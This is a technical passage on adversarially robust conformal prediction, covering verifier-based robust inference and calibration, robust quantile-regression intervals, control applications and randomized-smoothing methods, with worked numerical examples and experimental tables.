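Symmetry enters only in line 1, and probability only in line 5, which is ordinary conformal prediction on clean data. Lines 1 to 4 hold for all points of the ball at once, which gives

P[Y ∈ C_ε(x̃) for every x̃ ∈ B_ε(X)] ≥ P[S(X, Y) ≤ q] ≥ 1 − α

This is the strong form of robust coverage. The published theorem gives only the weak form, but its proof also works when the perturbation depends on the data. The attacker may study the test input, its true label, the network's weights, the calibration set and q before choosing x̃, but this doesn't help if the clean score is at most q. However, the attacker must not be able to choose which clean examples arrive. Submitting an unusually hard photograph, instead of altering a random one, would invalidate line 5.

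Massena and colleagues point out that an event containing "for every x̃" may not have a well-defined probability, but that it does if the score is continuous and the input space is closed and convex.

### The small network's prediction set

In the two-input network from the previous section, the output f is the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit. At the input (0.5, 0), the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.731, so "cat" scores 0.269 and "dog" scores 0.731. Only "cat" scores below q = 0.45, so the ordinary prediction set is {cat}.

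The attacker may have changed each coordinate by up to 0.5, so the defender needs best-case scores over that ball. With two labels, the best-case score of "dog" is simply the lower bound on the probability of "cat". The bounds from the previous section give:

| Method applied to the logit difference | Best-case score of "cat" | Best-case score of "dog" | Robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier | 0.119 | 0.500 | {cat} |
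| CROWN, best slope 0.75 | 0.107 | 0.469 | {cat} |
| CROWN, slope 1 | 0.095 | 0.438 | {cat, dog} |
| IBP | 0.076 | 0.378 | {cat, dog} |

All four sets are valid. The first row shows that "dog" never scores below 0.5 in the ball, so the clean input's ordinary set could not have contained "dog". IBP and CROWN's default slope add the label only because their bounds are loose. Even a complete verifier would add it if the defender bounded the two logits separately, since combining those bounds gives 0.378 again.

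Because the defender knows q before the input arrives, the verifier only has to determine whether the best-case score exceeds q, not its exact value. Here "dog" enters the set if its probability reaches 0.55 somewhere in the ball, which happens if f falls to −log(0.55/0.45), or about −0.201. The lower bounds 0 and −0.125 rule this out, but −0.25 and −0.5 do not. A defender can therefore start with IBP and use more computation only on the labels that IBP fails to exclude. Branch and bound also needs less computation, because it can drop each branch once that branch's lower bound is above −0.201.

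### Robust calibration

Robust calibration moves the verifier's work to the calibration set. For each calibration example, the verifier bounds the probability of the true label over the ball around x_i, and the defender records the worst-case score

s⊤_i = 1 − f⊥(x_i)_{y_i}

The raised threshold q⊤ is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these scores. A received input then needs only an ordinary run of the network:

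C_ε(x̃) = {y : S(x̃, y) ≤ q⊤}

Suppose the nine calibration examples from the first section have the invented worst-case scores 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.33, 0.40, 0.47, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.85. At α = 0.2 the threshold is again the eighth smallest score, which has risen from 0.45 to 0.66. A label now enters the set if its probability is at least 0.34, down from 0.55. On the attacked cat photograph, "cat" scores 0.62, "dog" 0.43 and "horse" 0.95, so the set is {cat, dog}, which again contains the true label. On the clean photograph the scores are 0.38, 0.67 and 0.95, and the set is still {cat}. With the same threshold, the small network also returns {cat}, since "dog" scores 0.731.

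The attacked test score is not exchangeable with the worst-case calibration scores, so the proof uses a quantity that nobody computes, the exact maximum M(x, y) of S(x′, y) over x′ in B_ε(x). Let M_i be its value on calibration example i, and let q* be the threshold that the exact values M_1, …, M_n would give.

1. M treats every clean example alike, so M_1, …, M_n and M(X, Y) are exchangeable. Hence M(X, Y) ≤ q* with probability at least 1 − α.
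2. The verifier is sound, so s⊤_i ≥ M_i for every i. Raising numbers in a list cannot lower its k-th smallest, so q⊤ ≥ q*.
3. Every x̃ in B_ε(X) satisfies S(x̃, Y) ≤ M(X, Y), because M is the maximum over that ball.
4. Whenever M(X, Y) ≤ q*, it follows that S(x̃, Y) ≤ M(X, Y) ≤ q* ≤ q⊤ for every x̃ in the ball, so the true label is in every C_ε(x̃).

This is the strong form again. Symmetry is not needed, because each ball is centred on a clean input. Jeary and colleagues justify line 1 by replacing each example with its worst point and treating the results as independent draws from a new distribution, but exchangeable scores are enough, as in the ordinary method.

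If the verifier is complete and the scores have no ties, line 1 holds with probability exactly k/(n+1), where k is the rank that sets the threshold. Robust calibration then has almost exactly the requested coverage against the strongest attacker. Robust inference can exceed its target coverage even with a complete verifier, because the ball around x̃ contains many points besides the original input, and the true label may fit better at one of them.

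The construction is also a special case of the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which extends conformal prediction from missed labels to other losses. The method handles adversarial perturbations by calibrating on each example's largest loss over all permitted perturbations. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, this gives the threshold above. With nine examples and α = 0.2, at most one worst-case score may exceed the threshold, which again gives 0.66.

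### Loose bounds and timeouts

Both proofs use the verifier only through an inequality, s⊥ ≤ min S in one and s⊤ ≥ max S in the other. The results therefore hold for any sound verifier, and Jeary and colleagues call them verifier-agnostic. A defender can use different verifiers for different examples, or run several on the same example and keep the tightest bound. Treating calibration examples unequally in this way would normally destroy exchangeability. Robust calibration remains valid because line 1 applies to the exact values M_i, and the verifier's bounds enter only in line 2, where they can move the threshold in only one direction.

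The same reasoning applies when the verifier runs out of time. If it returns nothing for a label during inference, the defender includes that label in the prediction set. If it returns nothing for a calibration example, the defender records a worst-case score of infinity, or equivalently 1, since this score never exceeds 1.

The effect of a timeout during calibration depends on which example times out. In the example with nine scores, a timeout on the hardest example replaces its score of 0.85 with infinity and leaves the threshold at 0.66. A timeout on the easiest example replaces 0.12 with infinity, which raises the threshold, the eighth smallest score, to 0.85. With two timeouts the threshold is infinite, so every prediction set contains every label. Larger calibration sets can tolerate more timeouts. With the 4,500 examples that Jeary and colleagues used and α = 0.1, the threshold is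 the 4,051st smallest score, which stays finite with up to 449 timeouts.

Discarding the examples that timed out would be a mistake because the defender would be calibrating on easier examples while test inputs still include hard ones. If the two hardest of the nine timed out, the remaining seven would give a threshold of 0.55, which looks far more useful than infinity but doesn't account for the hard inputs.

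In *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026) take the same approach when people or programs must check the calibration labels and some checks are unfinished. Their calibration score is the position of the first acceptable answer in a ranked list. An unfinished search gives a lower and an upper bound on that position, and the upper bound may be infinite. They prove that a threshold computed from the upper bounds keeps its coverage no matter when checking stops. They also compute a threshold from the lower bounds, and once the two thresholds are equal, further checks cannot change the result. With this stopping rule, spreading the checks across examples took 15% to 82% fewer checks than finishing one example at a time and produced identical prediction sets.

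A network verifier could save work in a similar way. In the nine-score example, the first seven bounds could each be as loose as 0.66 without changing the threshold, so IBP might suffice for most of them. A computationally intensive search is worthwhile only for the examples near the threshold. An attack program can supply the lower bounds on the worst-case scores.

### What the robust sets contain

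Jeary and colleagues prove that, for the same input, both robust sets contain the ordinary one. In robust inference, the ball around x contains x, so s⊥(x, y) ≤ S(x, y), and every label in the ordinary set is also in the robust one. In robust calibration, each worst-case score is at least the clean score, so q⊤ ≥ q. Coverage on clean inputs is therefore at least that of the ordinary method.

Robust inference has the stronger property that its set at x̃ contains the ordinary set of every input in the ball, and so every label, right or wrong, that the clean input would have received. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski explain robust methods in general by this inclusion, but it can fail for robust calibration. Suppose a test example's true label has a clean score of 0.40 and a worst-case score of 0.70. The ordinary method includes the label on the clean input, since 0.40 is below q = 0.45, but an attacker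 can make robust calibration exclude it by pushing its score above q⊤ = 0.66. If the clean score is instead 0.50 and the worst-case score is 0.60, the ordinary method excludes the label even without an attack, while robust calibration includes it under any attack in the ball. Robust calibration still provides its overall coverage guarantee, but the examples it covers under attack may differ from those the ordinary method covers on clean inputs.

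### Choosing between the two

Robust calibration suits a system that answers many queries or has to answer quickly. The verifier runs once for each calibration example, before deployment, and each new input takes no more computation than in ordinary conformal prediction. Verification also takes less work per example than in robust inference, because calibration needs a bound only for the true label. With 200 labels, a softmax bound for one label uses 199 logit differences, so 4,500 calibration examples require a total of 895,500 one-sided bounds, computed once. Robust inference needs up to 200 × 199 = 39,800 bounds for every new input, and at that maximum it passes the calibration total on the 23rd input. Starting with bounds that are quick to compute reduces the work, but the total still grows with the number of queries. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend calibration-time bounds for the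 same reason when there are many labels.

Robust inference suits a system in which ε changes. Its calibration step does not involve ε, so a defender who suspects a stronger attack can verify a larger ball around that input, whereas robust calibration would have to recompute its threshold. The defender could prepare thresholds for several radii in advance, but each threshold may fail on a different α-share of examples, so choosing the radius after seeing the input can raise the total failure rate above α. With robust inference, the defender can choose the radius after seeing the input, because the single event S(X, Y) ≤ q guarantees coverage for all radii. The chosen radius must still be at least as large as the actual attack.

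Neither variant always gives smaller sets, although robust inference had a slight advantage on the three image collections that Jeary and colleagues tested. If the verifier shifted every score by the same amount d, lowering the test scores by d would give the same sets as raising the threshold by d. Massena and colleagues note this for bounds from a single Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. A verifier's shifts vary from one input to the next, so the two methods differ. The threshold in the worked example rose by 0.21, which gives every label at test time the same allowance, whereas robust inference gives each label its own. "Dog" needs an allowance of 0.281 to come down from 0.731 to 0.45 and enter the set. The complete verifier gives it 0.231, which keeps it out, and CROWN's default slope gives it 0.293, which lets it in.

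### Other scores

The proofs apply to any score whose extremes a verifier can bound. The score 1 − f(x)_y is convenient because it depends on one probability, but its uneven coverage of easy and hard inputs leads many users to prefer adaptive prediction sets (APS), from *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020). The APS score adds up the probabilities of all labels that the model considers more likely than y, and then adds part of the probability of y itself:

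S(x, y) = Σ f(x)_c + u f(x)_y, with the sum over labels c for which f(x)_c > f(x)_y

The method draws u at random between 0 and 1, once per example, to break ties.

This score is harder to verify because the verifier has to bound every probability and also determine which labels can overtake y within the ball. A simple lower bound is the sum of f⊥_c over labels c that are certainly ahead of y, meaning f⊥_c > f⊤_y, plus u f⊥_y. A matching upper bound is the sum of f⊤_c over all labels c other than y that might be ahead, meaning f⊤_c > f⊥_y, plus u f⊤_y. Both bounds are sound, but they can be very loose when several labels are close together.

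Part of the looseness comes from the score itself, which jumps whenever two labels swap places in the ranking. In the small network with u = 0.5, the APS score of "dog" is above 0.75 whenever "cat" is even slightly ahead. At the input (0.5, −0.5) the two labels tie, "cat" drops out of the sum, and the score falls to 0.25. Even a complete verifier must therefore report 0.25 as the best case for "dog", while the simple bound gives 0.06. Because of these jumps, APS also lacks the continuity that Massena and colleagues assume.

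*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes two later variants that depend even more directly on ranks. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for labels far down the ranking. Sorted adaptive prediction sets (SAPS) replace most of the sum with the top probability and the label's rank. For both, the verifier would have to count the labels that certainly rank ahead of y and those that possibly do. It can get these counts from the logit differences without computing the softmax.

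Massena and colleagues go the other way and choose a score that is easier to bound:

S(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((g_y − b)/T)

Here g_y is the logit of y, and b and T are constants. The score depends on only one logit, so exact bounds on that logit give exact best-case and worst-case scores. In their CIFAR-10 test, this score gave smaller robust sets than the softmax score, but slightly larger sets in ordinary conformal prediction.

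### When the ball is not symmetric

Line 1 of the proof for robust inference fails if the attacker's rules allow a move from x to x̃ but not back. Suppose an attacker can only brighten a pixel, by at most 0.2, and changes its value from 0.5 to 0.7. A defender who applies the same rule to the received pixel verifies the range from 0.7 to 0.9. This range leaves out the clean value, so the bound can be sound for the whole range and still give no protection.

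Percentage limits cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. An attacker who may change a measurement by up to 10% can turn 100 into 90. Since 10% of 90 is only 9, the range around the received value ends at 99 and excludes the original value.

The remedy is to verify the inverse ball, which Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, define as the set of all inputs from which the attacker could have reached x̃:

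B⁻¹(x̃) = {x : x̃ ∈ B(x)}

B⁻¹(x̃) is the range from 0.5 to 0.7 for the pixel and from about 81.8 to 100 for the measurement. Replacing B_ε(x̃) with B⁻¹(x̃) makes line 1 true by definition and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged. For ℓp balls of fixed radius, the two sets are the same. Robust calibration still uses the attacker's ball B, because it starts from clean inputs and accounts for what the attacker might do to them.

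The difference can decide which method is practical. In one of the 2026 paper's examples, an attacker inserts tokens (words or pieces of words) into a text. Deleting a token reverses an insertion, so if the attacker may insert one token, a received sentence of six tokens has at most seven possible originals, which are the sentence itself and the six versions with one token missing. For robust inference, the defender can run the model on all seven and take each label's lowest score, which is the exact best-case score and requires no verifier. Robust calibration has to allow for every possible insertion. A clean sentence of five tokens has six places for a new one, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are up to 300,000 sentences to consider for a single calibration example. If the attacker deletes tokens instead, robust inference has to consider the larger set of sentences and robust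 calibration the smaller one.

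## Robust prediction intervals for regression

When a model predicts a number, its prediction set is an interval instead of a list of labels. The simplest score is the absolute error, S(x, y) = |y − f(x)|, which gives the interval f(x) ± q. Every interval has the same length, 2q, whether the output is easy or hard to predict. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) lets the length vary with the input, and the verifier-based method for regression builds on its procedure.

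### Conformalized quantile regression

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) trains two networks, f_low and f_high, to estimate a low and a high quantile of y for each input. With a coverage target of 90%, these are usually the 5% and 95% quantiles, so f_high(x) should be a number that y exceeds in only 5% of cases with input x. Training minimises the pinball loss, which for an estimate ŷ of the quantile at level τ is

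τ(y − ŷ) if y > ŷ, and (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) otherwise

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for an estimate one unit too low and 0.05 for an estimate one unit too high. Training therefore raises the estimate until about one label in twenty lies above it.

The interval from f_low(x) to f_high(x) has no coverage guarantee yet, and Romano and colleagues found that neural networks can produce intervals that contain the truth much too rarely. Calibration corrects this with the score

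S(x, y) = max{f_low(x) − y, y − f_high(x)}

If y lies outside the interval, the score is its distance from the nearer end. If y lies inside, the score is that distance with a minus sign. The threshold q is the usual quantile of the calibration scores, and the prediction set is

C(x) = [f_low(x) − q, f_high(x) + q]

Calibration widens intervals that were too short (q > 0) and shrinks intervals that were too wide (q < 0). Using the absolute error as the score cannot shrink intervals, because it is never negative. Coverage follows from the same ranking argument as in classification, because y lies in C(x) exactly when S(x, y) ≤ q.

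On simulated data whose spread varied with the input, the absolute-error method gave intervals of length 2.91 everywhere. CQR's intervals averaged 1.99, and both methods covered about 91% of test points.

One network with two outputs can replace the two separate networks, which saves computation because the quantiles share most of their parameters. Users can also calibrate the two ends of the interval separately, with one threshold for labels that fall below the interval and another for labels that fall above it. This limits the rate of each kind of error, whereas a single threshold limits only their combined rate.

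### Deriving the robust interval

Robust inference in classification checks each label's best-case score against q. Regression has infinitely many possible values of y, so the defender cannot check them one by one. Jeary and colleagues instead solve for all the values that would pass the check.

Suppose a verifier has bounded both quantiles over the ball around x, with f_low between f_low⊥ and f_low⊤, and f_high between f_high⊥ and f_high⊤. At every input in the ball, f_low − y is at least f_low⊥ − y, and y − f_high is at least y − f_high⊤. The best-case score is therefore

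s⊥(x, y) = max{f_low⊥ − y, y − f_high⊤}

A maximum is at most q exactly when both of its terms are. The first term requires y ≥ f_low⊥ − q and the second requires y ≤ f_high⊤ + q, so robust inference (VRCP-I) returns

C_ε(x) = [f_low⊥ − q, f_high⊤ + q]

Robust calibration (VRCP-C) uses the opposite bounds, because a calibration label fits worst when the interval closes in on it:

s⊤(x_i, y_i) = max{f_low⊤ − y_i, y_i − f_high⊥}

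The quantile of these scores is the raised threshold q⊤, and the interval for a received input is [f_low − q⊤, f_high + q⊤]. The coverage theorems from the previous section apply to both constructions without change.

Suppose f_low is 2.0 and f_high is 4.3 for some input, and q = 0.2. The ordinary interval is [1.8, 4.5]. Over the perturbation ball, the verifier bounds f_low within [1.8, 2.3] and f_high within [4.0, 4.6]. Robust inference gives [1.8 − 0.2, 4.6 + 0.2] = [1.6, 4.8], which increases the interval's length from 2.7 to 3.2.

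Suppose this input belongs to the calibration set and its label is 4.1. The label is 0.2 below the upper quantile, so its ordinary score is max{−2.1, −0.2} = −0.2. In the worst case, f_high drops to 4.0 and the label is 0.1 above it, so the score rises to max{−1.8, 0.1} = 0.1. If the threshold also rose by 0.3, to 0.5, robust calibration would return [1.5, 4.8] for this input.

### What separate bounds lose

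The best-case score combines the lowest f_low with the highest f_high, even though there may be no single input that produces both. For y = 3.2 in the example, the formula gives max{1.8 − 3.2, 3.2 − 4.6} = −1.4. If f_low reaches 1.8 only where f_high is 4.0, the score at that input is −0.8, so the bound of −1.4 is sound but not exact.

This looseness rarely affects the interval, because 3.2 belongs to it either way. As x′ moves through the ball, the ends of its ordinary interval move continuously. If none of these intervals is empty, their union has no gaps and runs from the lowest f_low − q to the highest f_high + q. A complete verifier therefore returns exactly this union.

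The exception is a threshold so negative that some ordinary intervals are empty. Suppose f_low ranges from 0 to 1, f_high = f_low + 1, and q = −0.7. The lower endpoint of each ordinary interval is then 0.4 above its upper endpoint, so all of them are empty, yet the separate bounds give [0.7, 1.3].

Bounding the two quantiles separately adds no slack to the worst-case calibration score, because the score is the larger of two maxima, which need not occur at the same input. Bounding the difference between two outputs, which helped so much with the softmax, therefore brings no benefit in ordinary uses of CQR. The remaining slack comes from the verifier's bounds on each quantile.

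### Three reinforcement-learning tasks

Jeary and colleagues tested both variants in simulated two-dimensional worlds from PettingZoo, a library of environments for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by collecting rewards. The worlds contain moving agents and fixed circular landmarks. There were three tasks:

- In Adversary, two good agents try to reach a goal landmark while avoiding one adversary. There are two landmarks.
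- In Spread, three agents cooperate to minimise their distance to each of three landmarks.
- In Push, one adversary tries to keep one good agent as far as possible from a single landmark.

The dataset for each task had 5,000 random starting configurations, with 25 simulated runs of five steps from each. The regression model received the initial state of the world and predicted the 5% and 95% quantiles of the total reward over the five steps. The configurations were split into 1,000 for training, 2,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. The quantile regressors were small networks with three linear layers and ReLU activations, trained without protection against attacks.

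CROWN computed the bounds for ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which computes the loss gradient once and moves every input coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The next table gives coverage and average interval length over 50 random splits, with a coverage target of 0.9.

| Task | ε | Ordinary | VRCP-I | VRCP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
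| Adversary | 0.01 | 0.871 / 0.480 | 0.928 / 0.605 | 0.910 / 0.534 |
| Adversary | 0.02 | 0.834 / 0.484 | 0.951 / 0.673 | 0.923 / 0.606 |
| Adversary | 0.04 | 0.745 / 0.490 | 0.985 / 0.855 | 0.966 / 0.806 |
| Spread | 0.01 | 0.864 / 0.595 | 0.929 / 0.690 | 0.908 / 0.663 |
| Spread | 0.02 | 0.834 / 0.602 | 0.958 / 0.769 | 0.935 / 0.762 |
| Spread | 0.04 | 0.768 / 0.612 | 0.991 / 0.992 | 0.977 / 1.054 |
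| Push | 0.01 | 0.891 / 0.643 | 0.917 / 0.687 | 0.905 / 0.674 |
| Push | 0.02 | 0.875 / 0.646 | 0.934 / 0.721 | 0.910 / 0.711 |
| Push | 0.04 | 0.841 / 0.652 | 0.961 / 0.800 | 0.924 / 0.795 |

In all nine settings, both robust methods met the coverage target and ordinary conformal prediction missed it. The robust methods lengthened the intervals by an amount that depended heavily on the task and the radius. VRCP-C lengthened them by 5% on Push at radius 0.01 but by 64% on Adversary at radius 0.04, where VRCP-I lengthened them by 74%.

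A single gradient step is a weak attack. A stronger one could lower all these coverages, though not below 90% for the robust methods, so it is hard to tell how much of the robust methods' excess coverage comes from loose bounds and how much from the weak attack. The table includes no smoothing-based method because those available for comparison handled only classification. Zargarbashi and colleagues later noted that the guarantee of their one-sample method also applies to regression.

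### Why robust inference gives longer intervals here

VRCP-I had the longer intervals in eight of the nine settings, although it had the smaller prediction sets in image classification. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as 0.800 against 0.795 on Push at radius 0.04, but the gap on Adversary at radius 0.01 is 13%. Jeary and colleagues describe VRCP-I as more conservative without a loss of efficiency, which does not fit these interval lengths. They do not explain the reversal, but it may follow from the formulas.

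VRCP-I lengthens the ordinary interval by (f_low − f_low⊥) + (f_high⊤ − f_high), while VRCP-C lengthens it by 2(q⊤ − q). As in classification, the two differ because the bounds are looser for some inputs than for others. VRCP-I's average length includes every loose bound in full, so if 1% of test inputs get intervals that are 2 units too long, the average grows by 0.02. Equally loose bounds on 1% of the 2,000 calibration examples can move VRCP-C's threshold up by at most 20 places in the ranking, which may increase its value by much less.

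VRCP-I has two advantages in classification that it lacks in regression. First, the softmax compresses changes near zero, so the best-case score of a very unlikely label may barely move, whereas raising the threshold gives every label the same allowance. Second, a label's score can fall a long way without reaching q, which leaves the set size unchanged. A regression interval grows whenever its ends move outward, however slightly.

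This explanation is untested, since the averages don't show how the bounds vary between inputs. Spread at radius 0.04 is also an exception, because VRCP-I had both the shorter intervals and the higher coverage. Adjusting the width to each input seems to have helped there.

### Score-change bounds in control

Robot controllers face a similar problem even without an attacker. Suppose a self-driving car predicts a pedestrian's path, and calibration shows how far the real path usually strays from the prediction. The car uses this distance as its safety margin. A new margin changes how the car drives, which changes how the pedestrian reacts, so the old calibration scores no longer apply.

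*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) treats a change of driving plan like an attack, and adds to the threshold a bound M on how far the new plan can raise the score. M is the size of the change multiplied by a constant that depends on how strongly the car and the pedestrian respond at each step. The limits on the pedestrian's response are assumptions, because the pedestrian's true behaviour is unknown.

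*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, June 2026) applied the same idea to controllers that rely on a learned model of a machine's motion. Control barrier functions (CBFs) keep a system inside a safe region, and control Lyapunov functions (CLFs) steer it towards a target state. The score is the model's largest error during a run, and the controller allows for errors up to a margin r.

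One of their examples shows how badly an uncorrected threshold can fail. The system must keep a number x at or above zero, but the learned model reverses the effect of the controls. The controller that collects the calibration data happens to push x up, so every calibration run is safe. A new controller that uses the calibrated margin pushes x in the direction the model predicts is safe, which is actually down. With suitable constants, it drives x below zero in every run.

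They derive their bound on the change in score from Lipschitz constants of the true system, the learned model and the controller, not from a neural network verifier. The derivation uses Grönwall's inequality, which limits how quickly two trajectories can drift apart. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it can be very loose for long runs. A verifier could tighten the part that concerns the learned model, whose weights are known, but it cannot bound a physical system that isn't expressed as a network.

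The correction M depends on the new margin, which in turn has to include M. If changing the margin by one unit changes the score by at most κ, the new margin r must satisfy

r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|

With r_old = 2, q = 1 and κ = 0.3, the smallest solution is r = 1.6/1.3, or about 1.23. The controller can lower its margin, but not to the newly measured threshold of 1.

In a simulated maze with 17 circular obstacles, this rule reached a coverage of 0.998 against a target of 0.9. Calibrating only once gave 0.668, and recalibrating in every round without the correction gave 0.872. All three methods avoided every collision, so the experiment shows better coverage of the model error but no gain in safety.

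In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) extended the approach to teams of robots. In one simulation, three light and three heavy drones carry a load together, and the score for each type is the largest error in lifting force among its three drones. They calculated by hand that changing the margins by one newton could raise the score by at most 0.106 newtons for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones. This calculation also used the equations of motion and the load-sharing algorithm, not a network verifier. Final coverage was 99.93% for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%.

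Other control research does use a verifier, but after conformal prediction instead of inside it. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the errors of a neural network that perceives the system's surroundings, then verifies that the controller is safe for all errors within those bounds. Letting the bounds vary with the system's state gave tighter safety guarantees for a simulated car that has to climb a hill.

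## How smoothing-based methods bound the score

A verifier needs the network's weights, and its computation grows with the network's size. Randomized smoothing avoids both by changing the score instead of analysing the network. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and averages the scores. The average always changes slowly from one input to the next, at a rate that depends only on the noise, even though the network's own score may change abruptly.

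### Why the average changes slowly

Let v be Gaussian noise, which adds to every coordinate of the input an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For a score between 0 and 1, the smoothed score is the expected value

m(x, y) = E[S(x + v, y)]

The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and an attack of ℓ2 size ε moves the whole cloud by ε. The average rises most if the score is 0 on one side of a flat boundary and 1 on the other, and the attack pushes the cloud straight across. In that case m equals Φ(z), where z says how far the centre of the cloud lies on the high side, in units of σ, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The attack adds ε/σ to z. No other score with the same clean average can rise further, so

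m(x̃, y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(m(x, y)) + ε/σ)

Gendler and colleagues' randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP) uses Φ⁻¹(m) as its nonconformity score. An attack can raise this score by at most ε/σ, so adding ε/σ to the threshold restores coverage.

Suppose the threshold on the average score is 0.45 and σ = 2ε. Applying Φ⁻¹ to 0.45 gives −0.126, adding ε/σ = 0.5 gives 0.374, and applying Φ gives a new threshold of 0.646. If the true label's clean average is 0.38, a perturbation can raise it to at most 0.577, which is below 0.646, so the label stays in the set.

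Increasing σ reduces the shift ε/σ but adds noise that makes the images harder to classify. Gendler and colleagues found that σ = 2ε worked well in their tests. This choice makes the shift 0.5 at every radius, so it loses much of the benefit of a weak attack when the radius is very small. For ε = 0.02, it raises the threshold of 0.45 to 0.646, whereas σ = 0.25 would give a shift of 0.08 and raise the threshold only to 0.482. Jeary and colleagues used σ = 2ε at ε = 0.02 for the smoothing methods they compared with their own.

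Smoothing protects coverage to some degree even without the higher threshold. On CIFAR-10, an attack of size 0.125 designed for smoothed models reduced the smoothed score's coverage only to 86.8%, while a standard attack reduced the ordinary method's coverage to less than 30%. Part of this gain comes from training, since only the smoothed score used a network trained on noisy images.

### The error of a sampled average

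Nobody can compute m exactly for a neural network, so RSCP estimates it from noisy copies, 256 for CIFAR-10 and 64 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. The bound ε/σ applies to the exact average, and Gendler and colleagues left the estimate's error to future work. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) showed in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that this omission invalidates RSCP's guarantee in practice.

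Putting a confidence interval around every calibration score does not solve the problem, because all the intervals must hold at once. With 10,000 calibration examples and 99.9% confidence in each, the chance that every interval is correct is about 0.0045%.

The corrected method, RSCP+, makes the estimate itself the score. These estimates are random, but each example gets the same number of independent noise draws, so they remain exchangeable and the clean coverage guarantee needs no correction. Sampling error matters only for the test input, where the defender has to connect the estimate on the clean input with the estimate on the attacked one. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1 strays from its expected value. Except with probability β, the error in a given direction is at most

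b = √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

For N = 1,024 and β = 0.001, this is √(6.91/2,048), or about 0.058. Halving it takes four times as many noisy copies.

RSCP+ needs this allowance twice, once for the clean input and once for the attacked one. It calibrates at coverage 1 − α + 2β to pay for the two possible failures, and then includes a label if its estimated score is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + ε/σ) + b

With q = 0.45 and σ = 2ε, this cutoff is 0.646 for an exact average, 0.757 for 1,024 copies and 0.864 for 256. With 256 copies, the cutoff passes 1 once q reaches about 0.64, and the prediction set then includes every label. In Yan and colleagues' tests with 256 copies, RSCP+ returned every label for every image on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels.

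Their remedy, the post-training transformation (PTT), reshapes the score so that few true labels score close to the threshold, where a shift does the most damage. The first step replaces each score with its rank, between 0 and 1, among the scores of 500 separate labelled examples. The second applies a steep sigmoid centred at 0.9, which maps ranks of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 to 0.0003, 0.5 and 0.9997. Neither step changes the order of the scores, so the sets of ordinary conformal prediction stay the same. The transformation has to come before the averaging, because the bound of ε/σ would no longer hold if the smoothed score were stretched.

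At radius 0.125, PTT reduced the average set from 10 labels to 2.29 on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 26.1 on CIFAR-100. Retraining the network for small robust sets reduced the CIFAR-100 average to 18.3 but did not help on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at radius 0.25, PTT with the score 1 − f(x)_y still gave all 1,000 labels. Yan and colleagues then replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which gives a smaller allowance when the sampled scores vary little, and the average set shrank to 59.1 labels. Increasing the number of sampled copies to 4,096 reduced the average CIFAR-10 set from 2.29 labels to 1.82.

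PTT is not guaranteed to make the sets smaller, and Yan and colleagues constructed a case in which it may fail. It also needs a separate set of labelled examples, and Jeary and colleagues point out that the benefit depends on how well these examples represent the calibration set.

### Using the whole distribution

A bound based only on the average noisy score has to allow for a score that jumps between 0 and 1, even if the noisy scores barely vary. This makes the bound looser than necessary. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) avoids this with CDF-aware sets (CAS), which use the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the noisy scores. The CDF gives the fraction of scores below each level.

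Suppose half the noisy copies of an input score 0.3 and the other half 0.5, so the average is 0.4. With ε/σ = 0.5, the upper bound from the average alone is 0.597. CAS instead bounds the fraction of copies that score above each level. After the input is shifted, all copies still score between 0.3 and 0.5, and the fraction above any level between these two can rise from 0.5 to at most Φ(0.5), or 0.691. The average can therefore reach at most 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.691 = 0.438.

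The disadvantage is that the defender has to estimate a whole distribution for each input and allow for sampling error. On CIFAR-10, CAS's sets grew quickly when it used fewer than 2,000 copies per input. On ImageNet, every set contained all 1,000 labels at 90% coverage even with 2,000 copies, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski lowered the target to 85% to compare CAS with their method, BinCP.

### One yes/no question per noisy copy

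BinCP, or binarized conformal prediction, records only whether each noisy copy of an input scores at or below a cutoff τ. The user fixes a fraction, such as 0.6, and calibration finds the smallest τ for which enough true labels have at least 60% of their noisy scores at or below τ. This makes τ an ordinary conformal threshold for a new score, the 60th percentile of a label's noisy scores.

An attack can reduce the fraction from 0.6 to no less than

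Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − ε/σ)

which is 0.403 for ε/σ = 0.5. At test time, BinCP therefore includes every label with at least 40.3% of its noisy scores at or below τ. If a true label passes the 60% test on the clean input, it passes the 40.3% test after any attack in the ball.

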